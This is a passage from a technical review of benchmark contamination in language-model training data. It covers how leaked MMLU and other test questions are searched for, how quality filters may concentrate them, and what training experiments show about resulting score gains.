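Running these searches over a whole crawl requires an index. Xu and colleagues start from a suffix array, which lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All positions where "Increasing the credit" begins are next to each other in this list, so the program can find the first and the last and count the copies without reading the rest. A full suffix array is several times as large as the text, so they store a compressed form, an FM-index, that is 44% of the text's size. Indexing 46 terabytes took 50 days on one machine. Searching DCLM-Baseline for a 50-character string then takes under two seconds.

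The index is slow at finding documents that contain two given strings, so it is poorly suited to rules like Li and colleagues' that require both a question and an answer option. It is better for looking up a question and then inspecting the pages that contain it.

### Questions with and without answers

A page that gives a question but not its answer can't directly teach a model the answer. To see how often the answer was there too, Xu and colleagues took one passage for each dirty question and had GPT-4o mini classify it. These are the results for all the tests together (the categories leave a few percent unaccounted for):

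| What the passage contains | DCLM-Baseline | Crawl from early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The question and its exact answer | 82.6% | 58% |
| The question and the answer in other words | 2.1% | 6.2% |
| The question only | 10.9% | 30.2% |
| Nothing related to the question | 1% | 3% |

The share of questions without answers is probably an overestimate. GPT-4o mini was given only 400 characters on either side of the match, and many quiz sites put the answer key at the bottom of the page. Xu and colleagues also looked at only one passage per question, so another copy elsewhere may have included the answer. The false alarms came from very short questions. For example, "Where do you buy vegetables?" is in a common-sense test but also appeared in a page of unrelated dialogue.

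Deleting only the matching text can leave the answer behind. If a developer removes the credit question but leaves "Ans: A", this does little harm, because a model learns nothing from the letter alone. But if the explanation below it also remains and restates the question in other words, the model could still learn the answer.

### Searching by meaning

To find reworded test questions, Yang and colleagues compute an embedding of every training text and every test question. For each question, they retrieve the few training texts with the most similar embeddings, then use GPT-4 to check whether each one rewords the question. Retrieving by embedding makes the search practical because GPT-4 only has to process a few texts per question.

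They tested this on three MMLU subjects: abstract algebra, sociology and US history. Each test used 100 pairs that matched a question with its reworded version, and 100 random pairs. The table shows the lowest and highest F1 scores (1 is perfect) across the subjects.

| Method | Original wording | Reworded in English | Translated into Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared run of 10 words | 0.82–1.00 | 0 | 0 |
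| Embeddings from an English model | 0.98–1.00 | 0.81–0.99 | 0–0.18 |
| Embeddings from a multilingual model | 0.94–1.00 | 0.11–0.99 | 0.94–1.00 |
| Embedding search plus GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.94–0.97 | 0.95–0.99 |

The zeros for shared runs are less informative than they look, because Yang and colleagues' method checks whether string matching can detect a reworded question and tries again if it can. People who reword a question without trying to hide it would probably keep more of the original phrases. The random pairs are also easy to reject, because two random questions rarely have much in common.

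Embeddings alone don't work well because no single threshold suits all subjects. Algebra questions resemble one another closely, so a similarity threshold of 0.4 would flag many unrelated ones. A threshold of 0.8 would give reasonable results for algebra but miss reworded sociology questions.

A model used to judge duplicates also makes errors. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, tested Gemini 3 Flash on 190 pairs of programming problems that they had labeled by hand. It wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates as duplicates. Because real duplicates are rare, even this low error rate can produce more false alarms than real finds. If 10 out of 1,000 candidate pairs were duplicates, a 5.5% error rate would produce about 54 false alarms and at most 10 real finds. They therefore had a stronger model check every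 pair that the first one flagged.

The other obstacle is computing time. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight H100 chips to embed 260 gigabytes of text. At that rate, the 16.7 terabytes of DCLM-Baseline would take about 25,000 chip-hours, more than six times the 3,700 used by the training run described at the start. A smaller embedding model would need less time. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a compromise, a fast search over trillions of tokens that lets individual words differ. It can find questions with similar wording or with different numbers, such as "Alice has 5 pens" in place of "Alice has 8 pens", but it still matches words in order, so it would probably miss a thorough rewording.

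### When is a reworded fact a leak?

Yang and colleagues found a reworded version of the Reuben sandwich question in FLAN, a collection of instruction-following training data. The reworded version describes the sandwich, including its corned beef, and then asks, "What is the meat in a reuben sandwich?" They count this as contamination, but an encyclopedia article on the Reuben sandwich also gives the answer, and nobody would want to remove that article from the training text.

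This problem is worse for MMLU than for tests of reasoning. Spiesberger and colleagues define a semantic duplicate as a training text from which a model can learn everything needed to solve the test question. This condition is fairly strict for a programming problem, but almost any clear statement of a fact would meet it for a question about that fact. A developer who applied the definition literally would delete the knowledge that MMLU is supposed to measure.

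A more workable rule for MMLU is to remove only texts that contain the same question. *IronLLM* (2026), a report on small models for robots and other devices, takes roughly this approach. It counts a text as contaminated only if it matches the test question in both meaning and the information requested, and it does not count related questions that were written independently. Someone still has to judge which questions are independent, since two teachers may well write nearly the same question about a topic such as the Reuben sandwich.

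### Choosing a threshold

Any search that gives a score needs a cut-off. Li and colleagues note that a cut-off of 20% overlap may produce many false positives, while 80% may miss real leaks. The best choice depends on the purpose. A low cut-off is fine for removing text before training, because each false positive removes only one page out of billions. But false positives distort estimates of how much leaks raised a model's score, because they put uncontaminated questions in the contaminated group.

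For the second purpose, Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, propose choosing the cut-off by its effect on scores. For each cut-off, they compute the estimated performance gain:

EPG = score on all questions − score on the questions marked clean.

If leaks helped the model, it should do worse on the clean questions, and the gain should be positive. But the largest gain can come from a tiny clean group whose score is mostly noise. They therefore choose the cut-off with the highest value of

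z = EPG / (σ / √N),

where N is the number of clean questions and σ is the standard deviation of the results on single questions.

For example, suppose a model scores 60% on all 14,042 MMLU questions, so that σ is 0.49. One cut-off leaves 10,000 clean questions, on which the model scores 58%, so the gain is 2 points and z is 4.1. A lower cut-off leaves only 1,000 clean questions, on which it scores 57%. The gain is 3 points, but z is only 1.9, so Singh and colleagues would choose the first cut-off.

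Singh and colleagues compared four ways of scoring overlap on 13 tests and seven models. On MMLU, the best method counted only the longest single match, as a share of the question's length. With it, they found a significant gain for all seven models, compared with only two or three when they used methods that add up all the matches. This fits the example in the first table, where phrases from two unrelated pages cover 64% of the question together but only 32% each. They also found that counting matches of 8 tokens or more worked best, even if the matches occur only once in the training text, and that allowing mismatches didn't help.

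Their cut-offs for MMLU are surprisingly low, between 0.08 and 0.12. At 0.08, a single shared run of 8 tokens is enough to flag any question shorter than 100 tokens, so either of the two unrelated pages would flag the credit question. Longer questions need a longer match, so the flagged group may contain a larger share of short questions, which could simply be easier. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows only a correlation. The method also favors whichever rule best separates questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong, whether or not a leak is the reason.

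Meta used this method for Llama 3 but couldn't estimate how much contamination raised scores on MMLU or MMLU-Pro. So many questions had a high 8-token overlap with the training text that no cut-off left a usable clean group. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* suggests that these tests may need other detection methods. On tests where Meta could make an estimate, the share of flagged questions was a poor guide to the gain. Meta flagged 52% of Natural Questions, a test based on search queries, and estimated a gain of at most 1.6 points. It flagged 85% of HellaSwag and estimated a gain of 14 to 15 points.

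### What string matching leaves behind

Spiesberger and colleagues measured how many semantic duplicates the usual methods would remove. They used embeddings and model judges, as described above, to search 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of its later training data for duplicates of questions from two programming tests, MBPP (short Python exercises) and CodeForces (programming contest problems). They then applied published decontamination methods to the confirmed duplicates.

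| Method | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's 50-character match | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| GPT-3's 13-word match | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| All methods combined, including others | 10.9% | 0.6% |

No single method removed more than 6.5%. This result doesn't carry over directly to MMLU, which was not tested. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs, the two problems had different descriptions and shared only the algorithm, so string matching cannot find them. Factual questions have no close equivalent to these pairs. For example, a reworded question about the parathyroid glands will usually still mention them.

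Olmo 3's developers had also removed text matching benchmark questions from part of the data before the search began. This took out the easiest duplicates, so the standard methods look worse than they would on raw text.

The methods also missed some easy cases. Spiesberger and colleagues classified 15.3% of the 1,150 CodeForces pairs, or about 176, as nearly word for word. All the methods together removed only 125 pairs of any kind, so they missed at least 50 of the nearly word-for-word pairs.

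### Current practice

Most developers still rely on string matching. Spiesberger and colleagues reviewed nine reports on well-known models and found that every named method looked for matching text. Where the reports gave a length, the matches were runs of 10 to 20 words or tokens. Only the report on Gemini 2.5 mentions a search by meaning, and it doesn't explain how that search works.

Developers differ mainly in what they delete from pretraining text when they find a match. Mizrahi and colleagues, in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, used a current version of GPT-3's procedure on the DataComp-LM pool. It cuts out the matching passages and discards a document if this splits it more than ten times. To spare common phrases, it ignores any run of words that occurs more than 10,000 times. Messmer and colleagues discard the whole document after a single match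 of 13 words, which also removes any answer key or explanation further down the page.

Discarding whole documents removes very little text. *FLUX* used a tool called decon to search about 62 million documents for matches to nine tests and removed only 243 documents, of which 117 matched MMLU. It describes the remaining text as contamination-free, but that claim is too strong because decon finds only exact and nearly exact copies.

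*Olmo 3* also uses decon on the text for midtraining, a shorter stage of 100 billion selected tokens that follows pretraining, and on the long documents used after that, but not on the main pretraining data. The tool first looks for runs of words from a test question, and it considers the answer and any accompanying passage only if it finds some. It therefore misses a reworded question that shares no long run of words with the original.

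Midtraining data is a sensible place to look for leaked questions, because much of it resembles exams. Olmo 3's mix includes 5.9 billion tokens of Reddit discussions that GPT-4o mini rewrote as multiple-choice questions. In a trial with 10 billion tokens, using these questions for half the tokens raised the MMLU score by 3 points over web text alone. But rewriting can hide leaked questions from decon, as rephrasing can in Nemotron-CC.

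Even exact copies of benchmark questions can end up in the data for later training stages. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a test of logic puzzles, in the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers. Olmo 3's developers have since corrected the mistake.

The data for these later stages is much smaller than pretraining data, so developers can use slower methods to search it. *IronLLM* searches its fine-tuning data with embeddings, but its pretraining text only for runs of five words. The pretraining search gives more weight to rare runs and compares the answer as well as the question, which should reduce false alarms on stock phrases. For Llama 3, Meta removed exact matches with test prompts from the data used after pretraining.

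*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) is NVIDIA's report on two recent open models that start from earlier Nemotron 3 models and are then trained to imitate a larger one on a trillion tokens of text. A search of the newly added text can't show which test questions the earlier models had already memorized, so the earlier models' training data has to be searched too.

NVIDIA also translated English documents, most of them from Nemotron-CC, into 22 Indian languages, producing about 2.8 trillion tokens. It used a small part of this text to train the larger of the two models further. If an English page contains the credit question, its Hindi translation does too, but a search for English words won't find it there. NVIDIA records the source of each translation, so a developer can search the English originals and delete every translation of a matching page.

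## Whether quality filters concentrate benchmark questions

Quality classifiers tend to give high scores to pages that resemble exams, and some of those pages contain real test questions. If a filter keeps leaked MMLU questions while discarding most other text, those questions become a larger share of the training data. Published counts of leaked questions seem to vary widely, mostly because researchers have counted different things.

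### Counting questions and counting documents

Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* is a public website that reports what share of each test occurs in several large datasets. It uses Xu and colleagues' search for 50-character strings and counts a question as present if at least 80% of its strings turn up. Godey and colleagues, who trained the Gaperon models, searched the training data of two open models, OLMo 1 and OLMo 2, for the full, exact text of each question.

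| Text searched | MMLU questions found | Search |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile, an open dataset from 2020 | 13.2% | Infini-gram mini |
| DCLM-Baseline | 28.4% | Infini-gram mini |
| Six single crawls from 2025 | 9.0–13.5% each | Infini-gram mini |
| OLMo 1's training data | 1% | Godey and colleagues |
| OLMo 2's training data | 24% | Godey and colleagues |

The figures for DCLM-Baseline and OLMo 2 agree fairly well, as they should, because OLMo 2's training data included DCLM-Baseline. Godey and colleagues probably found slightly fewer questions because their search requires the whole question to appear in one place. It misses copies with different formatting and falsely flags stock questions like "Which of the following statements is true?" But some of the leaks are certainly real. Godey and colleagues traced a substantial part of MMLU's Electrical Engineering questions to one educational website,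 which also gives the answers and explanations.

Li and colleagues flagged only 0.007% of the documents in DCLM-Baseline as containing MMLU questions. This is consistent with the 28.4% figure. The dataset has about 2.8 billion documents, so 0.007% is nearly 200,000, or about 14 for every MMLU question. Even if most of these are false positives, the rest could easily contain a quarter of the test's questions.

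*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* reports that NVIDIA removed about 0.09% of its post-training samples, which matched 6.0% of the questions in 30 tests. The gap between the share of data and the share of questions is even wider in *FLUX*, where 117 of 62 million documents contained 322 matches with MMLU. If each match is a different question, 0.0002% of the documents held 2.3% of the test.

A small share of matching documents is therefore weak evidence that a dataset is clean. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes a check on whether rewriting web pages spreads test questions. In the worst case, 0.057% of the rewritten documents shared a run of ten words with a test, which the paper calls negligible. But that is 5,991 of 10.5 million documents, which could contain a good part of a test. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, also describes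 contamination as rare. The models' developers removed 88,625 documents containing 197,149 matches, and 84.6% of those matches were from MMLU and MMLU-Pro.

The matching rule can affect the measured overlap more than the dataset does. Infini-gram mini reports that 0% of HellaSwag occurs in DCLM-Baseline. Godey and colleagues searched OLMo 2's data for only the last sentence of each HellaSwag prompt and its correct continuation. They found 19% of the items that come from WikiHow, typically in about 12 copies each.

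### The haystack experiment

To see whether quality filters could explain the jump from 1% to 24%, Godey and colleagues took 35 test questions:

- 15 from MMLU, with three for each of five subjects (college physics, anatomy, moral scenarios, computer security and high school geography);
- 10 from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems;
- 10 from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

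They turned each into a separate document containing the question, any answer options and the solution. They mixed these with 99,965 ordinary documents from FineWeb and used four classifiers to rank all 100,000.

The DCLM classifier put every MMLU and GSM8K question in the top 5%. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked them high, though less consistently, while Gaperon's classifier did not rank them noticeably higher than other text. The fourth classifier was a fastText model for textbook-like text, which Godey and colleagues say OLMo 1 used as its filter. In general, the classifiers that select better training text also ranked the test questions higher.

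The difference probably comes from what each classifier was trained to score highly. The DCLM classifier's positive examples are chat instructions and Reddit explanations, many of which have a short question, a direct answer and brief reasoning. Solved questions are much more common among these examples than on the web, so pages that consist of them score very high. Quizzes also fit FineWeb-Edu's focus on teaching.

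Gaperon's classifier learned from ratings that also covered depth and usefulness to a general audience. An exam question about a man with low calcium after thyroid surgery may be accurate and grammatical, but it has little depth and is no use to most readers. The classifier still didn't keep such questions out of Gaperon's training data. FineWeb-Edu supplied about 27% of the 8-billion-parameter model's training tokens, while English web text chosen by Gaperon's own classifier supplied only about 7%.

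The sample of 35 questions is small, but the DCLM result is too lopsided to be luck. If the 15 MMLU questions were a random sample, one could be 95% confident that the classifier puts at least 82% of documents containing such questions in its top 5%. The choice of subjects is a bigger concern, because the experiment covered only 5 of MMLU's 57 subjects and left out the largest, Professional Law.

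The hidden documents may also have scored higher because they were so short. Nait Saada and colleagues found that a classifier trained on OpenOrca, another set of machine-written answers, tended to give shorter texts higher scores. They did not test the DCLM classifier for this.

Real leaked questions usually share a page with other text, which affects the page's fastText score because the score depends on the average weight of all the words. Suppose a 60-word question has an average weight of 2, which gives a score of 0.88. On a 600-word page where the other 540 words average −1, the overall average is −0.7 and the score drops to 0.33. A forum post with one exam question could therefore fail the filter. A page of fifty solved questions should do about as well as the documents in the experiment. The electrical engineering website is a source of this kind.

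### How much more often a question appears

The effect of a filter on a leaked question is

concentration = k / f,

where k is the share of the question's copies that the filter keeps and f is the share of all text that it keeps. If a filter keeps 5% of the text and every copy of the question, the concentration is 1 / 0.05 = 20. Godey and colleagues give this figure for the DCLM classifier.

For example, suppose 100 pages in a pool of a billion contain the question about the man with low calcium, and all pages are equally long. Before filtering, one page in 10 million contains the question. If the filter keeps 50 million pages, including all 100, the share rises to one in 500,000. Training on 50 million pages would then include the question 100 times with the filter and about 5 times without it.

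But a filter can't add a question that its pool lacks. What it can do is decide which of the pool's questions end up in a much smaller training set. The table compares a random 5% of the pool with a filtered 5% that contains every copy:

| Copies in the pool | Average copies in a random 5% | Chance of at least one copy in a random 5% | Copies after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
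| 1 | 0.05 | 5% | 1 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 40% | 10 |
| 100 | 5 | 99.4% | 100 |

The filter can determine whether the model trains on a rare question at all, but it changes only how often the model trains on a widely copied one. Figures like the 28.4% count each distinct question only once, so they would miss most of the change in the last row.

The factor of 20 is too high for DCLM-Baseline, because Li and colleagues kept the top 10% of documents, which limits the factor to 10. In the sample that Mohri and colleagues used, deduplication and the classifier together kept 16% of the cleaned text (2.1% of the raw tokens, down from 13%), which limits the concentration per training token to about 6. This limit is lower because the kept documents were longer than average.

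The limit is about 48 when measured against the raw crawl. Most of that increase comes from removing foreign-language text and junk, which nearly every developer of an English dataset does anyway.

Filters can also make test questions rarer, so the effect depends on the filter. In the experiment by Seo and colleagues described earlier, the concentration of MMLU-Pro questions was about 1.3 with the word-frequency filter but about 0.6 with the perplexity filter.

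### Other explanations for the high counts

DCLM-Baseline alone contains 28.4% of MMLU, so the other sources that OLMo 2's developers used aren't needed to explain OLMo 2's 24%. Some of those sources could still have brought in MMLU questions. Such sources can matter a lot, as in *K2-Horizon*, where about two thirds of the removed documents came from four datasets, only two of them web datasets.

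Newer crawls don't explain it either. The Pile contains 13.2% of the questions although its text ends in 2020, the year MMLU came out, so many of the pages with these questions probably existed before the test did. The six crawls from 2025 show no upward trend. According to *Dolma*, the paper on the dataset behind OLMo 1, the dataset's documents come mostly from 2020 to 2022, so they are hardly older than the newest pages in DCLM-Baseline.

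The share of MMLU found in a crawl is also fairly stable from one crawl to the next, unlike that of some other tests. Infini-gram mini found 0.7% of GSM8K in one 2025 crawl and 74.2% in the next. Xu and colleagues traced most of the GSM8K matches in an earlier crawl to a single dataset on Hugging Face. A crawl that includes such a page can contain most of a test, while MMLU's questions seem to be scattered over many sites.

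The size of the pool is a more serious explanation. Li and colleagues selected DCLM-Baseline from many years of crawls, which gave them far more chances to include each question than a single crawl offers. Comparing DCLM-Baseline with a similar amount of unfiltered text can separate this effect from the filter's. DCLM-Baseline has 16.7 terabytes, roughly as much as two of the 2025 crawls. The two crawls with the highest counts contain 13.5% and 12.1% of MMLU, so together they contain between 13.5% and 25.6%, depending on how many questions they share.

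By this estimate, DCLM-Baseline has 1.1 to 2.1 times as many distinct questions as unfiltered text of about the same size. The estimate is rough because the 2025 crawls include many languages and come from later years. A sixfold concentration is still possible, since each question counts only once, however many copies there are.

The 1% for OLMo 1 is harder to explain. Dolma has 3 trillion tokens, not much less than DCLM-Baseline. Even a single unfiltered crawl contains about a tenth of MMLU, so the lack of a strong quality filter can't explain a figure as low as 1%. Dolma isn't especially clean otherwise, since its developers found over 90% of the test questions from several other benchmarks in it. They removed some test text, but only from tests of how well a model predicts ordinary documents.

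Dolma's cleaning may have damaged the MMLU questions, or the search may have missed them. For example, a rule that deletes lines without final punctuation would remove many questions that end mid-sentence, just before the answer options. So the jump from 1% to 24% is poor evidence for the effect of quality filters, even though it prompted the haystack experiment.

Kim and colleagues provide a better comparison because they searched samples of four datasets with the same rule, counting a match when a question shared 13 consecutive words with the dataset. They found the most MMLU matches in FineWeb-Edu, which fits the idea that educational filters concentrate test questions. They attribute the matches to encyclopedic passages, not to leaked answers. This is plausible for some of MMLU's history questions, which quote speeches and documents that also appear in textbooks. But the search left out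 the answers, so the number of matches alone can't show whether the answers had leaked.

A developer could determine whether a particular filter concentrates benchmark questions by counting the copies of each question before and after the classifier runs. None of these studies did so. *FLUX*'s developers removed matching documents before any other selection, so their filters had no exact copies left to concentrate.

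### Reasons to leave the questions in

Godey and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to decontaminate. When they developed Gaperon, they expected to compare it with models whose developers had not decontaminated thoroughly or had not disclosed their data, and they decided not to decontaminate either.

They describe the incentives with a simple game. Each developer chooses a contamination level c between 0 and 1 and receives

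u = m(c − c̄) − αc − βp(c) − γ,

where c̄ is the average level among competitors and m is the value of better test scores. The other terms are costs: α is the harm to the model's general abilities, p(c) is the probability of detection, β is the penalty for it, and γ is a fixed cost that applies only if c is above zero.

A developer's best level of contamination doesn't depend on its competitors' level, because mc̄ is the same whatever the developer does. If m is no larger than α, every developer does best with clean data. Now suppose m = 0.6, α = 0.2, β = 1, γ = 0.01 and p(c) = c². Contamination then adds 0.4c − c² − 0.01 to a developer's payoff, which is highest at c = 0.2, where it adds 0.03. When every developer chooses 0.2, nobody gains an advantage, and each ends up with a payoff of −0.09, compared with 0 if they had all used clean data.

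These numbers are invented for illustration, and Godey and colleagues did not measure the real values. The model understates the problem in one way, because it leaves out the effort of getting clean data. A developer who trains on web text has to find and remove the leaked questions, while leaving them in takes no effort.

The model also leaves out a good reason to decontaminate. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* points out that developers use the same tests to monitor training and choose between checkpoints, so leaked questions can lead them to choose a worse one. The same applies to choosing a filter by its MMLU score. A developer who wants a useful model needs accurate scores even if nobody outside the company checks them.

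Some developers act on this. *K2-Horizon*'s developers scan all their training data, and *Olmo 3* cites the Gaperon work when describing its decontamination. But neither Olmo 3's contamination search nor NVIDIA's covered the main pretraining text, where a quality classifier has its largest effect.

The risk of detection may also discourage contamination. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes public base models that, given a few solved examples and a new question, went on to reproduce other questions from the same test word for word, with the correct answers. The paper proposes counting every detected leaked question as wrong, which would remove the reward for memorizing it. It also reports that contamination worsened sharply within a month, so the risk has evidently not deterred everyone. This kind of check works best on models that have memorized large parts of a test. It would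 probably miss a model trained on a few extra copies of some questions because of a quality filter.

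## Testing whether leaked questions explain the gain

DCLM-Baseline contains 28.4% of the MMLU questions, and its classifier gives such questions very high scores. Leaks could therefore explain why models trained on it do well on MMLU. But a leaked question raises a model's score only if the model has memorized the answer and would otherwise have answered incorrectly. Researchers have tested for this in several ways, including comparing scores on two groups of questions and training new models.

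### Leaked questions against clean ones

The cheapest test needs no training. Godey and colleagues divided MMLU into questions whose exact text occurs in OLMo 2's training data and questions for which they found no match. They then measured how much better ten models did on the first group. These are six of them:

| Model | Advantage on leaked questions (points) |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.9 |
| Qwen2 7B | 5.1 |
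| OLMo 2 7B | 6.2 |
| Gaperon-Young 8B | 6.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.4 |
| Gaperon-Garlic 8B | 8.5 |

OLMo 2's advantage on the leaked questions is weak evidence of memorization, because Gaperon-Young has exactly the same advantage and nobody deliberately trained it on test questions. Gaperon-Young may have seen some anyway, since its developers never decontaminated its training text. But all ten models did at least 3.8 points better on the leaked questions, so the questions themselves probably explain part of the advantage.

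Godey and colleagues suggest this may be because the leaked questions are easier or because the facts needed to answer them appear on many other pages. Both are likely for a question such as which meat goes in a Reuben sandwich. Quiz sites copy it because the sandwich is well known, and a model can learn the answer from many menus and recipes.

The last row of the table shows Gaperon-Garlic, a version that Godey and colleagues deliberately trained on the MMLU test set. Its advantage on the other questions over the "clean" ones was 2 points larger than the previous version's, though one would expect it to shrink because Garlic had seen the clean questions too. Godey and colleagues suspect that Garlic memorized some questions more easily because earlier training text had already contained them. Whatever the reason, the size of this gap is a poor measure of how much leaks raise a model's score.

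The comparison can also miss a real effect. Suppose 30% of the questions have leaked, and these are the hard ones. Without the leak, a model would answer 30% of these and 50% of the others correctly, for a total score of 44%. The leak then raises its accuracy on the leaked questions to 50%. The total rises to 50%, but the comparison shows no advantage because both groups have the same score. Dropping the leaked questions doesn't reveal the gain either, because the score on the rest is also 50%.

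Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, simulated this situation with MMLU questions. They used two models trained on the same text, except that one was also trained on test questions, so they knew the correct adjustment. Dropping the leaked questions worked well when the leaks were unrelated to difficulty, but failed when the leaked questions were the hard ones.

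### A rough bound

Even a flawed comparison is useful for checking whether leaks are anywhere near large enough to explain a filter's gain. Let q be the share of questions that leaked, L the model's accuracy on them and K its accuracy on the rest. The total score is qL + (1 − q)K. If the model would have scored K on every question without the leaks, they added

qL + (1 − q)K − K = q(L − K).

With 28.4% of the questions leaked and a 6.2-point advantage on them, this comes to 0.284 × 6.2, or about 1.8 points.

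The largest gain to explain is the 13.5 points between Li and colleagues' models trained on FineWeb-Edu (37.3%) and DCLM-Baseline (50.8%). If FineWeb-Edu had no leaks, the DCLM-Baseline model would need an advantage of about 48 points (13.5 / 0.284) on the 28.4% of questions leaked in its training data to produce the whole gain. It would have to answer roughly 85% of the leaked questions correctly and 37% of the others.

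Both assumptions favor the leak explanation. The rule Li and colleagues wrote for MMLU flagged 0.009% of the documents in FineWeb-Edu and 0.007% of those in DCLM-Baseline, so FineWeb-Edu is not free of leaks. The 28.4% refers to all 3.8 trillion tokens of DCLM-Baseline, but the model trained on only 280 billion, about 7% of them. The chance that it trained on at least one copy of a question is 7% if the dataset contains one copy and 54% if it contains ten.

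Another limit doesn't depend on the 6.2 points. A model that would otherwise score 37.3% can gain at most 62.7 points, on average, on leaked questions. Even if it memorized every leaked answer, about 22% of the test would have to be in its training data for its score to rise by 13.5 points.

Leakage is harder to rule out as the explanation for a smaller gain. It could account for FineWeb-Edu's 4-point gain over FineWeb with an advantage of only about 14 points on the leaked questions, if the same share of questions had leaked into FineWeb-Edu and none into FineWeb.

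The calculation could go wrong in several ways. Leaked questions may be harder than the rest, as in the example above, in which case the 6.2 points understate what the model gained. A leak may also help with questions that didn't leak, which raises K along with L and hides the effect. Finally, the search may have missed reworded copies, and if those covered the whole test, an average gain of 13.5 points per question would be enough to explain the gain.

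The 1.8-point estimate is also much lower than one by Singh and colleagues, who put the gain on MMLU at 10 points or more for the largest Llama 1 model (65 billion parameters). They found that larger models generally gained more from leaked text, so a 7-billion-parameter model might gain less. Their estimate has the same weakness as the comparison by Godey and colleagues, probably to a greater degree, because their low cut-off flags many questions that never leaked. Even so, the 1.8-point estimate needs evidence from models trained with and without the leaks.

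### Removing the matches and training again

In 2024, Li and colleagues deleted every MMLU question and option that their rule found in DCLM-Baseline, and trained a new 7-billion-parameter model on what was left. It scored 52.7%, compared with 51.8% for the model trained on the full text. They concluded that leaks had not caused their gains on MMLU.

The conclusion is reasonable for the 13.5-point gap but too strong for a gap of a few points. The comparison uses only one model trained on each version, and a difference of 0.9 points between single runs means very little. The paper also reports 50.8% elsewhere for a model trained on the same amount of DCLM-Baseline, so two of its scores for the unmodified dataset differ by a point. If scores vary between random seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, the result is compatible with leaked questions raising the score by as much as about 2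 points. With a standard deviation of 2 points, it is compatible with an increase of almost 5.

The deletion was also incomplete, because the rule misses reworded copies and leaves explanations in place. The experiment shows that removing verbatim MMLU questions did not visibly lower the score, but it doesn't measure what reworded copies contributed.

When Messmer and colleagues removed whole documents instead of just the matching strings, their filter's English lead fell by 2 points. The drop could be noise, but it is also about what the rough bound predicts.

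Kim and colleagues tested in two ways whether leaked questions explained their word-count filter's gain on seven tests of school science and common sense. First, without retraining the models, they dropped every test question that shared 13 consecutive words with the training text. The filter's gain changed by at most 0.05 points. Then they removed the matching documents from DCLM-Baseline, ran the filter again and trained a new 1.34-billion-parameter model. The gain fell from 4.13 points to 3.40.

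The second test can detect more than the first because it deletes the whole page from the training data instead of only dropping the flagged question from the score. A page with one leaked question often has forty others on the same subject, and a model that learns from the whole page may improve on questions that no search flagged. The 0.7-point drop could come from losing that improvement or from noise, since average scores on the seven tests varied between seeds by up to about half a point.

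MMLU was not one of the seven tests, and Kim and colleagues don't rule out that leaks affected MMLU scores. In samples of up to a million documents from each dataset, 1.39% of MMLU questions had a match in FineWeb-Edu, compared with 0.64% in DCLM-Baseline and 0.37% in C4. The higher rate in FineWeb-Edu is one more reason to doubt that leaks put DCLM-Baseline ahead of it.

### Inserting questions on purpose

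Removing leaked questions depends on finding them. Researchers can avoid that problem by adding questions to the training data themselves, choosing at random which ones the model reads and how often. Because the choice is random, differences in difficulty can't explain why the model does better on the inserted questions.

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, mixed questions from seven tests into FineWeb-Edu and kept 10,000 others out. MMLU made up about 22% of the questions. They trained these models on the Chinchilla amount of text (20 tokens per parameter):

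| Parameters | Questions never inserted | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Including four copies of a question in about 32 billion tokens raised the larger model's accuracy by more than 15 points. Even a fairly small leak can therefore raise scores substantially, and the effect is greater in a larger model.

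But the effect faded as the amount of other text grew. Twelve copies gave the 124-million-parameter model an advantage of 18 points when it trained on twice the Chinchilla amount, but no significant advantage at 15 times the Chinchilla amount. In another run, Bordt and colleagues inserted all the copies early and then continued training on clean text. After five more Chinchilla amounts, the model did no better on questions that had appeared 144 times in its training text than on questions that had never appeared there.

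Part of this forgetting comes from weight decay, which also shrinks the traces of earlier updates. The share of an update from step t₁ that is left at step t₂ is

w = (1 − γλ)^(t₂ − t₁)

for a constant learning rate γ and weight decay λ. With γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, about 5% of an update remains after 100,000 steps. The models forgot faster than this formula suggests, because later updates also overwrite earlier ones.

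New text helps a model forget leaked questions. When Bordt and colleagues continued training by repeating the same 100 million tokens, the advantage on inserted questions stopped falling before it reached zero. Copies spread evenly over training also had a stronger effect than copies bunched at the beginning or end. This is a problem for a developer who trains on a small filtered dataset many times, because the model sees the leaked questions at regular intervals.

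These results imply that some filter comparisons are more vulnerable to leaks than others. The 7-billion-parameter models that Li and colleagues trained on 280 billion tokens had about twice the Chinchilla amount of data, and a dozen copies of a leaked question can still have a large effect in that range. The 1.71-billion-parameter models that Penedo and colleagues trained on 350 billion tokens had about ten times the Chinchilla amount, so FineWeb-Edu's 4-point gain is less likely to come from leaks than its small size suggests.

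Bordt and colleagues also tested a larger model, a partly trained OLMo-7B, by adding four copies of every question from HellaSwag, WinoGrande, ARC-Easy and PIQA to its training data. Average accuracy rose by 17 points, but 87% of that gain disappeared after they continued training on ordinary text for 13% of the remaining run. They did not include MMLU, and the gain might fade at a different rate on factual questions than on common-sense completions.

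### The Hubble models

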